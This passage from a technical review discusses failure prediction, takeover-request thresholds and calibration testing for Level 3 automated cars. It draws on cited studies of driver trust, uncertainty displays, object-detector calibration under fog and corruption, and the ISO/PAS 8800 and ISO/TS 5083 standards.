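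For these results, the researchers chose the alarm threshold using the test routes. When they set it on the validation routes and then tested 220 new routes, the false alarm rate ranged from 2.7% to 6.4% across driving models, and SRP warned before 69% to 72% of failures.

A monitor may not need access to the driving model's internal data. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained monitors to predict when the path planned by the driving model VAD would differ from the recorded one by more than two metres on average. They scored each monitor by the chance that it would rate a random failure as riskier than a random success, so guessing would score 0.5. A monitor given VAD's internal planning data scored 0.868, while one given only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal data to the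 second monitor brought no clear improvement. The same held for other definitions of failure, such as touching the road boundary.

SRP outperformed three output-based monitors, but the best of these mainly measured how much the plan kept changing, whereas Advani and colleagues trained their output monitor on labelled failures. SRP's advantage may therefore come partly from its training.

#### Turning a score into a probability

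A predictor can be good at ranking moments by risk without giving usable probabilities. Because failures are rare, researchers often give them extra weight in training, as Liang, Lou and colleagues did, and this inflates the predicted probabilities. If each failure counts 20 times as much as an uneventful moment, a well-trained model will output about 17% when the real probability is 1%. Dividing the odds by 20 corrects this distortion, but engineers must still check the result against observed failures before comparing it with a threshold based on the harm from each type of error.

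### When a request is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the system will fail within the stated time if it keeps driving, and let F be the harm such a failure causes if the car has not issued a request. Let R be the burden a request places on the driver, whether or not it was needed, and let q be the probability that a failure still causes that harm when the car has issued a request.

If the car carries on without a request, the expected harm is pF. If it issues one, the expected harm is R + pqF. The request is worthwhile when

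pF > R + pqF, or p(1 − q)F > R

and the threshold is therefore

p = R / ((1 − q)F)

With R = 1, F = 1,000 and q = 0.1, this gives 1/900, or about 0.11%. At exactly that probability, the car would make 899 unneeded requests for each one that preceded a failure. The rule allows this many because a failure counts as 1,000 times as bad as an interruption. The next table gives the threshold for other illustrative values.

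| Chance of harm despite the request (q) | F is 100 times R | F is 1,000 times R | F is 10,000 times R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The ratio of F to R has the greatest influence on the threshold and is the hardest value to justify. Estimating F requires putting crashes of different severity on one scale. R includes the annoyance of putting down a book, the chance that a hurried driver makes a mistake, and the danger of the car stopping on the motorway if the driver doesn't respond. Two manufacturers could reasonably choose ratios, and therefore thresholds, that differ by a factor of ten.

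Like any threshold on the estimate, this one also depends on calibration.

### How the driver and the minimal risk manoeuvre affect the threshold

A request can still end in harm if the driver takes over in time but handles the situation badly, or if nobody takes over and the minimal risk manoeuvre goes wrong. If u is the chance that the driver doesn't take over in time, d the chance of harm after a takeover, and m the chance of harm in the manoeuvre, then

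q = (1 − u)d + um

Suppose d is 2% and m is 30%. With ten seconds' warning, 0.8% of the faster drivers in the earlier illustration and 12% of the slower ones would not take over in time, so q is about 2% for the faster group and 5% for the slower one. With 4.2 seconds, those shares rise to 26% and 62%, and q rises to about 9% and 19%. The threshold stays between 0.10% and 0.12% for all these values of q.

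Oddly, the rule's threshold rises with q, so a driver who is less likely to respond well would get a request only at a higher risk. This is because the rule compares requesting now with never requesting, and a request is worth less if the driver can't make good use of it. In practice, the car could also wait a few seconds before making the request.

To compare asking now with asking later, let q₁ be the chance of harm after an immediate request and q₂ the chance after a delayed one. Suppose the delay would show for certain whether a failure is coming, so that the car never makes an unneeded request if it waits. Waiting then has an expected cost of p(R + q₂F), and asking now is better when

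p > R / (R + (q₂ − q₁)F)

If waiting cuts the warning from 10 seconds to 4.2, the threshold is about 1.4% for the faster group and 0.7% for the slower one. Slower drivers should get the request at a lower probability because delay harms them more. Waiting a few seconds rarely shows for certain whether the automation will fail, so the best threshold probably lies between these figures and the 0.1% from the simpler rule.

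A better automatic response reduces m. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, which estimates the probability of a collision along the planned path. When the simulated car braked to a standstill at high estimated risk, the collision rate of the UniAD driving model fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, without any action by a driver. The scenarios were designed to be dangerous, so the result gives little indication of how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, where the vehicle behind might hit it.

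### Why most requests would be unneeded

As with the driver monitor's alarms, most requests will be unneeded if the event they warn of is rare. Suppose that one driving minute in 1,000 leads to a failure, and that the predictor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. In 100,000 minutes, it detects 95 of the 100 failures and raises 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 requests, or about 9%, are needed. The driver gets a request roughly every hour and a half.

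As in a staged test of driver monitoring, a high share of failures can hide how often alarms would be false when failures are rare. RiskMonitor caught half of the collisions in its simulated scenarios, and 95% of its alarms were correct, but about half of all the samples led to a collision. Those results imply a false alarm rate of about 2.7%. With the same detection and false alarm rates, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct if only one case in 1,000 led to a collision.

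Under the decision rule, the 1,094 requests are still well worth issuing. With q at 0.1, answering 95 failures in time avoids 85,500 units of harm, while the requests themselves add 1,094. But this assumes that unneeded requests don't change how drivers respond to needed ones.

If frequent false alarms made drivers careless enough to raise q from 0.1 to 0.2, the 95 detected failures would cause another 9,500 units of harm. That is about 9.5 units for each of the 999 unneeded requests, so R would be about 10.5 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 0.11% to about 1.3%. Unneeded requests can therefore do more harm by making drivers careless than by interrupting them.

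### How drivers react to an unreliable system

Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured how trust changes with a car's performance. The 42 participants, all university students, completed three online sessions. In each, they watched ten videos in which the car always succeeded or always failed, then 20 more in which it handled 95%, 80% or 70% of the situations. They rated their trust after each of those 20 videos.

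Participants trusted the more accurate car more, although nobody had told them its accuracy. Trust fell sharply after a failure, and took longer to adjust in people who began with ten failures than in those who began with ten successes. But accuracy had no significant effect on how often participants' takeover decisions matched what the car could handle.

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about unneeded requests, because its failures were situations that the car mishandled, such as hitting a broken-down lorry in fog. Drivers may see an unnecessary request as much less serious. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues also cite a study in which the first takeover request strongly reduced trust, but trust then increased from the first request to the eighth. So repeated requests don't always reduce trust, at least over a short experiment.

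Drivers may take a system's accuracy into account only when they have enough time. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked people to rate the gains and losses of following or ignoring a car's advice, for example to avoid a collision. The researchers weighted these ratings by the car's accuracy to calculate the best decision. In simulator studies with 54 participants each, people came close to that decision when they had more than 3.5 seconds. With less time, they tended to take the cautious action whatever the car advised.

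If takeover requests work similarly, drivers of a car that is often wrong might still obey its urgent requests but start to question its early ones. This would most affect systems that predict failures well in advance.

### A graded display or a single request

A car could show its uncertainty continuously to help prepare the driver for a takeover request. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested this in *Automation Transparency* with 34 people in a driving simulator. They varied the fog, which reduced visibility from about 1,000 metres to 90, and whether participants had an uncertainty display. The display showed a heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. All participants did a visual search task on a tablet during a 20-minute drive, which ended with a takeover request seven seconds from a stopped vehicle.

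People with the display took over more safely. Their lowest time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for people without it, and they swerved less sharply. They didn't take over significantly faster, so the benefit probably came from knowing more about the traffic beforehand. Their trust fell as visibility got worse, while the other group's trust hardly changed.

Participants who used the display reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks even in clear conditions. Before the request, they spent about 12% of the time looking at the display. The heartbeat also followed the fog exactly, which a real failure estimate would not do. If dirt on a lens made the estimate too low, the display could reassure drivers just when they needed to look up.

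A larger simulator study, *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024), gives more reason for caution. Its 215 participants watched videos projected in front of the windscreen. One group saw only the video. A second also saw coloured bars beside it that grew with the car's uncertainty. For a third, the video disappeared at high uncertainty and a message to check the surroundings appeared. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruption.

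The interruptions led people to alternate between the video and the road, and adding the bars strengthened this effect. Bars without interruptions worsened monitoring compared with the video alone, so a display that people can ignore may be worse than no display.

An alert shortly before the request is a simpler alternative. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested one in an online study with 60 participants. Participants rated scenarios with the alert higher for notice time and preparedness, and better understood why the request was made. These were mainly judgements about simulated scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than the safer driving that Kunze and colleagues measured.

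For a Level 3 car, a brief alert followed by a firm request seems better than a continuous display. The fallback user has no duty to monitor the system, and a display that works only if they keep checking it partly restores that duty. The alert can also have a lower threshold than the request. If an alert counts as a loss of 0.1 units and reduces q from 0.3 to 0.1, it is worthwhile above a failure probability of 0.05%. Unlike a request under Regulation 157, the alert could end if the risk passed. Its frequency would still need a limit, because drivers could learn to ignore it too.

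### What is known about production cars

No manufacturer appears to have stated in a public document that an estimated failure probability triggers takeover requests in a production Level 3 car, or to have given the threshold. Drive Pilot's published limits concern conditions such as speed, road type and weather, and don't show whether its software also used internal confidence estimates.

BMW's research comes closest to showing that a production car uses such a threshold. Kuhn, who worked in the company's automated driving division, lists a "threshold probability for triggering takeover" among the symbols in a thesis. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used more than 2,600 disengagements from over six months of test drives with BMW development vehicles. This is evidence that BMW supported work on the method, but not that its Level 3 cars used it.

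Outside researchers have had little chance to test such predictors on real failures. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* describes a predictor that needs only the car's state and the number of detected objects, and notes that no public data on real disengagements was available at the time. Without such data, nobody outside a company can check whether its threshold corresponds to the intended risk.

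## Measuring calibration on validation data

Before release, engineers can compare the system's scores with the outcomes in the validation data to check whether the decision rule's 0.11% threshold corresponds to a real risk of 0.11%.

### The definition

A failure estimate is perfectly calibrated if

P(failure | score = s) = s

for every score s the system gives. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that nobody can check the equivalent condition for classifiers exactly, because a score can take any value and the data are finite. Engineers therefore group similar scores into bands, as in the driver-monitoring tests.

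### Preparing the data

The first step is to cut the recordings into windows of the same length as the forecast, such as 20 seconds. Each window gets the score the system gave when the window started and a label for whether the system failed before the window ended. The windows should not overlap, because if a new one began every second, a single failure would count 20 times.

Labelling is difficult because the system estimates what would happen if the car carried on, which nobody can observe once a test driver steps in. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation, but some cases will stay doubtful. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes ambiguous labels as a neglected source of calibration error. If engineers counted every intervention by a cautious test driver as a failure, a system could match its labels perfectly and still overestimate its risk.

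Engineers then divide the data into one part for fitting any correction to the scores and another for testing the result. Neither part should contain data used to train the predictor. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) reports results averaged over 20 random splits, each with 70% of the images for fitting and the rest for testing. A random split is fine for unrelated photographs, but neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so it would put near copies of the same scene in both parts and make the calibration look better than it is. Assigning whole drives to one part or the other avoids this. Repeating the split is still useful because it shows how much the result depends on which drives are used for testing.

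### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed failure rate in each band of scores against the band's average score. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Guo and colleagues used 15 bands of equal width, but for failure estimates the lowest band would run from 0% to 6.7% and contain almost every window, so bands that are much narrower at the low end work better. The table gives illustrative data for such a diagram, based on 300,000 test windows.

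| Score | Windows | Average score | Failures predicted | Failures observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03% | 180,000 | 0.01% | 18 | 20 | 0.011% |
| 0.03% to 0.11% | 80,000 | 0.06% | 48 | 88 | 0.11% |
| 0.11% to 0.3% | 30,000 | 0.2% | 60 | 63 | 0.21% |
| 0.3% to 1% | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 38 | 0.48% |
| Above 1% | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 95 | 4.8% |

The serious error is just below the threshold, where windows fail almost twice as often as their scores predict. Grouping all the windows into one wide band would have made the problem look minor, with 266 failures predicted and 304 observed.

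The expected calibration error (ECE) defined earlier for driver monitoring summarizes the diagram in one number. Here it compares average scores with observed failure rates, instead of confidence with accuracy, and is about 0.017 percentage points. A small ECE is easy to achieve on this data because only about 0.1% of the windows fail. Even a system that always reported a 0% risk would have an ECE of about 0.1 percentage points, far below the I3D driver-monitoring network's 16%.

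Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any band, for high-risk uses. In this example it would pick out the wrong band, because the largest gap, about 0.25 percentage points, is in the top band, where the car issues a request anyway.

A test report should therefore give the results on both sides of the threshold. In the band just below it, the observed rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09% to 0.14%, if the windows are independent. The report should also give the number of failures that would have occurred with no takeover request, which here was 108, compared with 66 predicted from the scores.

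### How an average hides the error that matters

Even with narrow bands, the ECE can be small when scores are badly wrong for one kind of driving. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that 99% of windows are perfectly calibrated and the other 1%, perhaps those with low sun and spray, score 0.05% but fail 0.5% of the time. The gap is 0.45 percentage points for 1% of windows, so the ECE is only 0.0045 percentage points. Yet every window in that 1% scores below the 0.11% threshold, although its real risk is more than four times the threshold.

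Without requests, a million windows in this group would produce 50 failures, whereas the scores predicted 5. Using the harm values from the earlier threshold derivation, the expected harm per window is 5 units without a request and 1.5 with one.

The reliability diagram may not reveal the group either. If 19 times as many well-calibrated windows also score 0.05%, the observed failure rate for all of them together is about 0.07%, which looks close enough to the predicted 0.05%. Engineers can find the error by drawing separate diagrams for low sun, spray, tunnels and other conditions, but they have to think of the right condition or combination first, and each division leaves fewer failures to count.

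### The Brier score and log loss

Two other measures score each window separately, so they need no bands. If sᵢ is the score for window i, and yᵢ is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

Lower values are better for both measures. On average, a system gets the lowest value by reporting the true probabilities, so it cannot improve its result by exaggerating. Both measures reflect calibration and the ability to tell risky windows from safe ones. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) uses a formula that separates these two components, with calibration error as one term.

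The Brier score is a weak test of very low probabilities. When a window fails, the penalty is only slightly higher for a predicted failure probability of 0.1% (0.998) than for one of 1% (0.980). Log loss separates the two more clearly, with penalties of 6.9 and 4.6, and is infinite if the system predicted 0%.

Neither the Brier score nor log loss would reveal the hidden group. If the predictor gives every other window a 0.1% chance of failure and those windows fail at that rate, correcting the group's scores would improve the Brier score by about 0.02% and log loss by about 0.9%. These measures are useful for comparing two versions of a predictor on the same data, but a good overall value doesn't show that the threshold is safe.

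### Correcting the scores

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling, which Roitberg and colleagues later applied to driver monitoring, the standard simple correction. For a network that chooses among several classes, the corrected confidence is

q = maxₖ [exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)]

where zₖ is the network's raw score for class k and T is the temperature. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the fitting data.

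For a forecast with only two outcomes, such as failure or no failure, the formula becomes

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

where z is the logarithm of the predicted odds. Temperature scaling then moves every estimate towards 50% or away from it. With T = 1.2, for example, a score of 0.11% rises to 0.34%. This cannot repair a predictor whose estimates are all too high because failures counted 20 times as much in training. Platt scaling can, because it replaces z/T with az + b. Setting a to 1 and b to −ln 20, or about −3.0, divides the odds by 20.

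Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the windows by score and fits the rising series of steps closest to the observed outcomes. Its drawback is that a step can contain very few failures. Near a risk of 0.1%, a step based on 2,000 windows would contain about two.

Guo and colleagues compared such corrections on image classifiers, and their results are given here as expected calibration error (ECE). One of the corrections was matrix scaling, which adjusts each class score using all the others.

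| Network and images | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.2% | 1.9% | 5.2% | 21.1% |
| ResNet-110, 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has about 10,000 parameters. The researchers fitted them on only 5,000 images, so the method overfit and made calibration worse on new images. Failures are scarce in driving data, so a correction with one or two parameters is usually safer.

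The study also helps explain why accurate networks can be overconfident. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, the network's classification error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss. A team that selects its network by accuracy alone could therefore pick a badly calibrated version.

These experiments are nearly a decade old and used networks that classify one image at a time. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that temperature scaling assumes the fitting and test data come from the same distribution, an assumption that also applied to these experiments.

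### Why object detectors are harder to calibrate

An object detector produces a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. Checking its calibration requires deciding which detections are correct. A box can have the right class but be slightly out of place, so the evaluator has to choose how much position error is acceptable.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the common measure of how well a predicted box matches the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose that 85% of detections with a score of 0.8 have an IoU above 0.5, but only 60% have one above 0.75. At that score, the same detector is underconfident if a correct detection requires an IoU above 0.5 and overconfident if it requires one above 0.75.

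#### Missed objects

A pedestrian the detector misses has no box and no score, so the miss doesn't appear in any score band. For example, a detector might report 800 boxes, each with a score of 90%, of which 720 contain pedestrians. Its calibration is perfect, but if 1,000 pedestrians were present, it missed 280.

*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) criticises metrics that count only correct and false detections, and recommends others that also cover the regions a network classifies as background. The review also found that calibration can change between stages of processing. In the detector Faster R-CNN, the step that turns raw output into a final list of boxes changed underconfidence about objects into overconfidence. Engineers should therefore test the scores that the rest of the car's software receives.

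A failure estimate for the whole driving task avoids part of this problem, since its time windows include failures caused by something the car missed.

#### Position and size

Detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) adapts ECE to object detectors. It can group detections by box position and size as well as by confidence score, which can reveal, for instance, that a detector is overconfident about small objects at the edge of the image. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) reports a confidence bias related to box size.

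Grouping detections by position and size as well as score requires far more data. The fullest version in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* divides score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height into five bands each, which makes 3,125 groups. Many of them would hold few detections or none. *Beyond Classification* (2023) proposes replacing the groups with a smooth average over similar detections, which removes the arbitrary band edges but still requires similar detections to average.

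Some detectors also predict how uncertain a box's position is, and engineers can test that prediction separately. If a detector gives a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, 90% of the true positions should lie within 0.41 metres of the predicted position. If the real standard deviation is 0.4 metres, only about 70% will. *Can We Trust You?* (2019) describes a correction for a lidar detector that applies isotonic regression to each element of the box, using validation data. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) uses the term "quantile calibration" for agreement between predicted intervals and observed positions.

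#### Disagreements about current detectors

Researchers disagree about whether to build calibration into a detector's training or correct its scores afterwards. *Beyond Classification* reports that adding a calibration term to training consistently reduced the error of several detectors. But according to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression, applied after training, beat Cal-DETR, a detector trained for calibration, by more than 7 points of D-ECE on the COCO image dataset. *Correctness Metric Matters* concludes that training for calibration is worthwhile only if it fixes something that later rescaling can't, such as an unsuitable definition of a correct detection.

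Kuzucu and colleagues also objected to how earlier studies compared detectors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that common protocols measure calibration on one set of detections and accuracy on another, so a detector can look good on both even if no single score threshold achieves both results. The remedy is to set the threshold the car would use and measure both calibration and accuracy on the detections that pass it.

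*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found many metrics but no unified benchmark for uncertainty in the 3D object detectors that automated cars need, and proposed one based on the nuScenes driving data. Without an accepted benchmark, published results don't support a general figure for how well calibrated current perception models are, so a manufacturer has to measure the calibration of its own models.

### How many situations a test needs

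The rule used earlier for failure-free hours also works for independent situations. If none of n situations ends in failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A test therefore needs about 3,000 independent situations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. It needs about 4,700 if one ends in failure and about 6,300 if two do.

All of these situations have to come from the band or group being evaluated. If low sun and spray make up 1% of driving, an engineer who collects windows at random needs about 300,000 to get 3,000 with those conditions.

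Consecutive video frames don't count as separate situations. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, all showing the same road, weather and traffic. Even windows from different parts of one drive resemble each other. If each drive supplies m windows and the correlation between outcomes within a drive is ρ, the effective number of independent windows is approximately

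n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 3,000 windows, 100 from each of 30 drives, with a correlation of 0.1 between windows from the same drive, the effective sample size is about 275. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 1.1%, which is ten times the takeover threshold. It would be 0.1% if the windows were independent.

BMW has published a way to reduce the amount of driving needed. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind the approval of the company's first Level 3 system in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, using simplified numbers. They estimate the failure probability of a component that failed f times in n independent trials as (f + 1)/(n + 2). For a sensor that missed none of 1,000 pedestrians, this gives an average, allowing for uncertainty, of about 0.1% rather than zero, with an upper 95% limit of about 0.3%.

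In one example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect someone. If the sensors fail independently, the combined system misses about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. Showing this by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

This method needs less data only if the sensors fail independently. If dense fog made all three sensors miss in one encounter out of 2,000, the combined failure rate would be at least 0.05%, about 45 times the estimate, and there would be a 61% chance that 1,000 encounters included no such case. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the data by any identifiable common cause and estimating the failure probability separately for each part. Their method is used before release to estimate average risk in a scenario, but an estimate that triggers takeover requests also has to be accurate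 from moment to moment.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in the safety-related systems of production cars. It sets out how a manufacturer should build an assurance argument for its own project, because ISO judged the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on every product. It has sections on categories of evidence, managing uncertainty, and choosing metrics and thresholds.

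*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the specification's requirements and applies them to a traffic sign detector. The manufacturer must derive safety requirements for the component, analyse how its datasets could be inadequate, and give every test case a pass/fail criterion. It must also test the component alone and as part of the integrated system, and report any conditions in which the component doesn't meet its requirements.

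In the example, the detector must find stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres and reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare. There is no calibration target. Mean average precision depends only on the order of the detector's scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A detector could therefore pass with very misleading probabilities.

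The test data in the example would also be poorly suited to measuring calibration. Hawkins describes a verification set, made by people outside the development team, with extra images of difficult conditions such as fog combined with a partly hidden sign in low light. These images help find weaknesses, but they make failures more common in the set than on the road. Engineers would have to weight the images by how often each condition occurs on the road before comparing scores with failure rates.

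ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), applies to complete Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It covers the safety case, criteria for acceptable risk, verification, validation and monitoring in service, and its examples include validation by calculating collision rates. An annex gives non-binding guidance on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. ISO has listed the document for revision since December 2025.

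Neither document has a heading that mentions calibration, although a manufacturer could include a calibration study under the headings on metrics or validation. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into measurable targets for each AI component, but that existing standards don't explain how to do this at Level 3. A manufacturer that relies on a failure estimate would therefore have to set its own target. For example, it could require that windows scoring just below 0.11% fail no more than 0.15% of the time, with 95% confidence, in each main combination of weather and light.

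## Testing calibration when sensor conditions change

A failure estimate that meets its calibration target on validation data can still become miscalibrated when rain, dirt or wear changes what the sensors record. Engineers can test for this by degrading the sensor data in steps and checking whether the estimated risk rises as fast as the observed failure rate.

### How weather and wear alter sensor data

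A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlights. Lidar sends out its own laser pulses and times their reflections, and radar detects reflected radio waves. The same weather can therefore ruin one sensor's data and barely affect another's.

Fog, for example, affects cameras, lidar and radar differently. Its droplets are about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is large enough to scatter light but tiny next to the 4-millimetre waves of a typical car radar. Light from an object crosses the fog once on its way to a camera, but a lidar pulse crosses it twice. In the earlier example with 200 metres of visibility, k was 0.015 per metre, so an object 100 metres away would keep e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast in the camera image. If fog weakens laser light about as much as visible light, the lidar would receive only e^(−3), or 5%, of the reflection it would get in clear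 air.

The table lists the main physical effects to expect. Their size depends on each sensor's design and its position on the car.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops on the lens blur the image, and spray hides vehicles | Drops weaken the pulses and cause false returns | Heavy rain and water on the cover weaken the signal |
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Range falls, and droplets cause false returns | Little effect |
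| Snow | Flakes hide objects | Flakes cause many false returns | Little effect until wet snow covers the sensor |
| Low sun | Glare hides part of the image | Sunlight adds background noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Images become noisy or blurred | Little effect | No effect |
| Dirt | Parts of the image become dull or disappear | Range falls in some directions | Thick mud or ice weakens the signal |
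| Ageing | The lens gets scratched or cloudy | The laser weakens and the window wears | Electronics drift |
| Misalignment | Objects appear in the wrong direction | Same | Same |
| Replaced parts | A new windscreen bends light differently | A new unit may differ in sensitivity or position | A new bumper or thicker paint distorts the signal |

*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents several of these effects around Beijing. Snowflakes added a lot of noise to the lidar data but affected radar less. On snowy days, the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures fogged the camera. Speed bumps and uneven roads briefly misaligned the camera and lidar data.

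If a sensor is misaligned by only half a degree, an object 100 metres ahead appears 0.87 metres to one side of its true position, which may be enough to make a vehicle there seem to be partly in the wrong lane.

Some conditions affect several sensors at once. Fog, rain and snow degrade both camera and lidar data, freezing slush can cover all three kinds of sensor, and a minor collision can knock several out of position. Agreement between the camera and the lidar is then weaker evidence that the road is clear.

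*Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the chance that at least one of n sensors fails as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each sensor's failure rate. With 12 sensors and a 1% failure rate, that is about 11%. The formula assumes independent failures, so it suits a broken cable better than a snowstorm, which can affect many sensors at once. Combining sensors helps, but according to *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), inconsistent performance in heavy rain, fog, snow and low light remains a critical problem.

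### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

If 80% of a detector's reports are correct in clear weather but only 60% are correct in fog, its average score must also fall by 20 percentage points for it to stay calibrated. In published tests, scores often fall less than accuracy does, but calibration error rises in some models and falls in others, by varying amounts.

#### Image classifiers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known early test, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested image-classification networks on photographs from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet collections, which they altered with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased.

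Temperature scaling fitted on undistorted images kept the calibration error low for small distortions, but the error rose significantly for larger ones. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) found the same pattern on ImageNet, where networks with standard corrections became more overconfident the more the images changed.

Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks gave the best results overall, though five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or large distortions, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone.

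One of Ovadia and colleagues' experiments is closer to estimating failure because it had only two outcomes, whether someone clicked on an advertisement or didn't. After they randomly changed some of the input data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. But clicks made up about 25% of the cases, so the result is weak evidence about probabilities near 0.1%.

#### Object detectors

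Results for detectors on driving images are less consistent. Munir, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift*, trained two detectors, FCOS and Faster R-CNN, on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They tested both on ordinary Cityscapes images, Cityscapes images with dense artificial fog, and daylight images from another driving collection, BDD100K. The table shows average precision (AP), where higher is better, and detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), where lower is better.

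| Detector and test images | AP | D-ECE, no correction | D-ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, Cityscapes | 44.9% | 15.1% | 25.3% |
| FCOS, artificial fog | 20.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| FCOS, BDD100K | 19.5% | 19.5% | 27.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, Cityscapes | 38.3% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, artificial fog | 22.7% | 8.4% | 6.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 23.3% | 16.3% | 13.7% |

In fog, FCOS lost more than half its AP and its calibration error rose by about 3 points. Faster R-CNN lost about 40% of its AP, but its calibration error fell from 16.2% to 8.4%. Munir and colleagues give no error bars, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

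A detector's calibration error can fall in fog even if its scores don't respond to the fog. For example, a detector might have an average score of 60% and be correct 76% of the time in clear weather. If fog cuts its accuracy to 68% and the scores stay the same, the error falls from 16 points to 8 only because accuracy has dropped closer to the scores. In thicker fog, accuracy could fall below 60%, making the detector overconfident. This may not be what happened with Faster R-CNN, but D-ECE alone can't rule it out because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

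Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) ran a larger test in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*. They trained detectors on the nuImages driving collection and tested them on 45,000 images, mostly of road scenes, from BDD100K. They then altered those images with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and noise, at three severities.

Image corruption raised Faster R-CNN's detection error, which combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, from 73.1% to 83.0%, but its calibration error fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. For a second detector, ATSS, detection error rose from 71.5% to 81.5% and calibration error fell from 8.8% to 6.8%. Both detectors could reject the most severely corrupted images without a penalty, so these results may leave out some of the worst cases.

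Switching from nuImages to BDD hurt performance more than corrupting the images did. Faster R-CNN's detection error was 54.3% on nuImages, almost 19 points lower than on the uncorrupted BDD images. The two datasets differ in cameras, places and traffic, and the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

A calibration correction can still help under some distribution shifts. Oksuz and colleagues fitted a simple linear correction on nuImages, and it reduced Faster R-CNN's calibration error on uncorrupted BDD images from 26.5% to 9.8%. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Kuzucu and colleagues found that isotonic regression also improved calibration in artificial fog, although the fog still made the detector locate objects less accurately.

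#### Results from 2024 onwards

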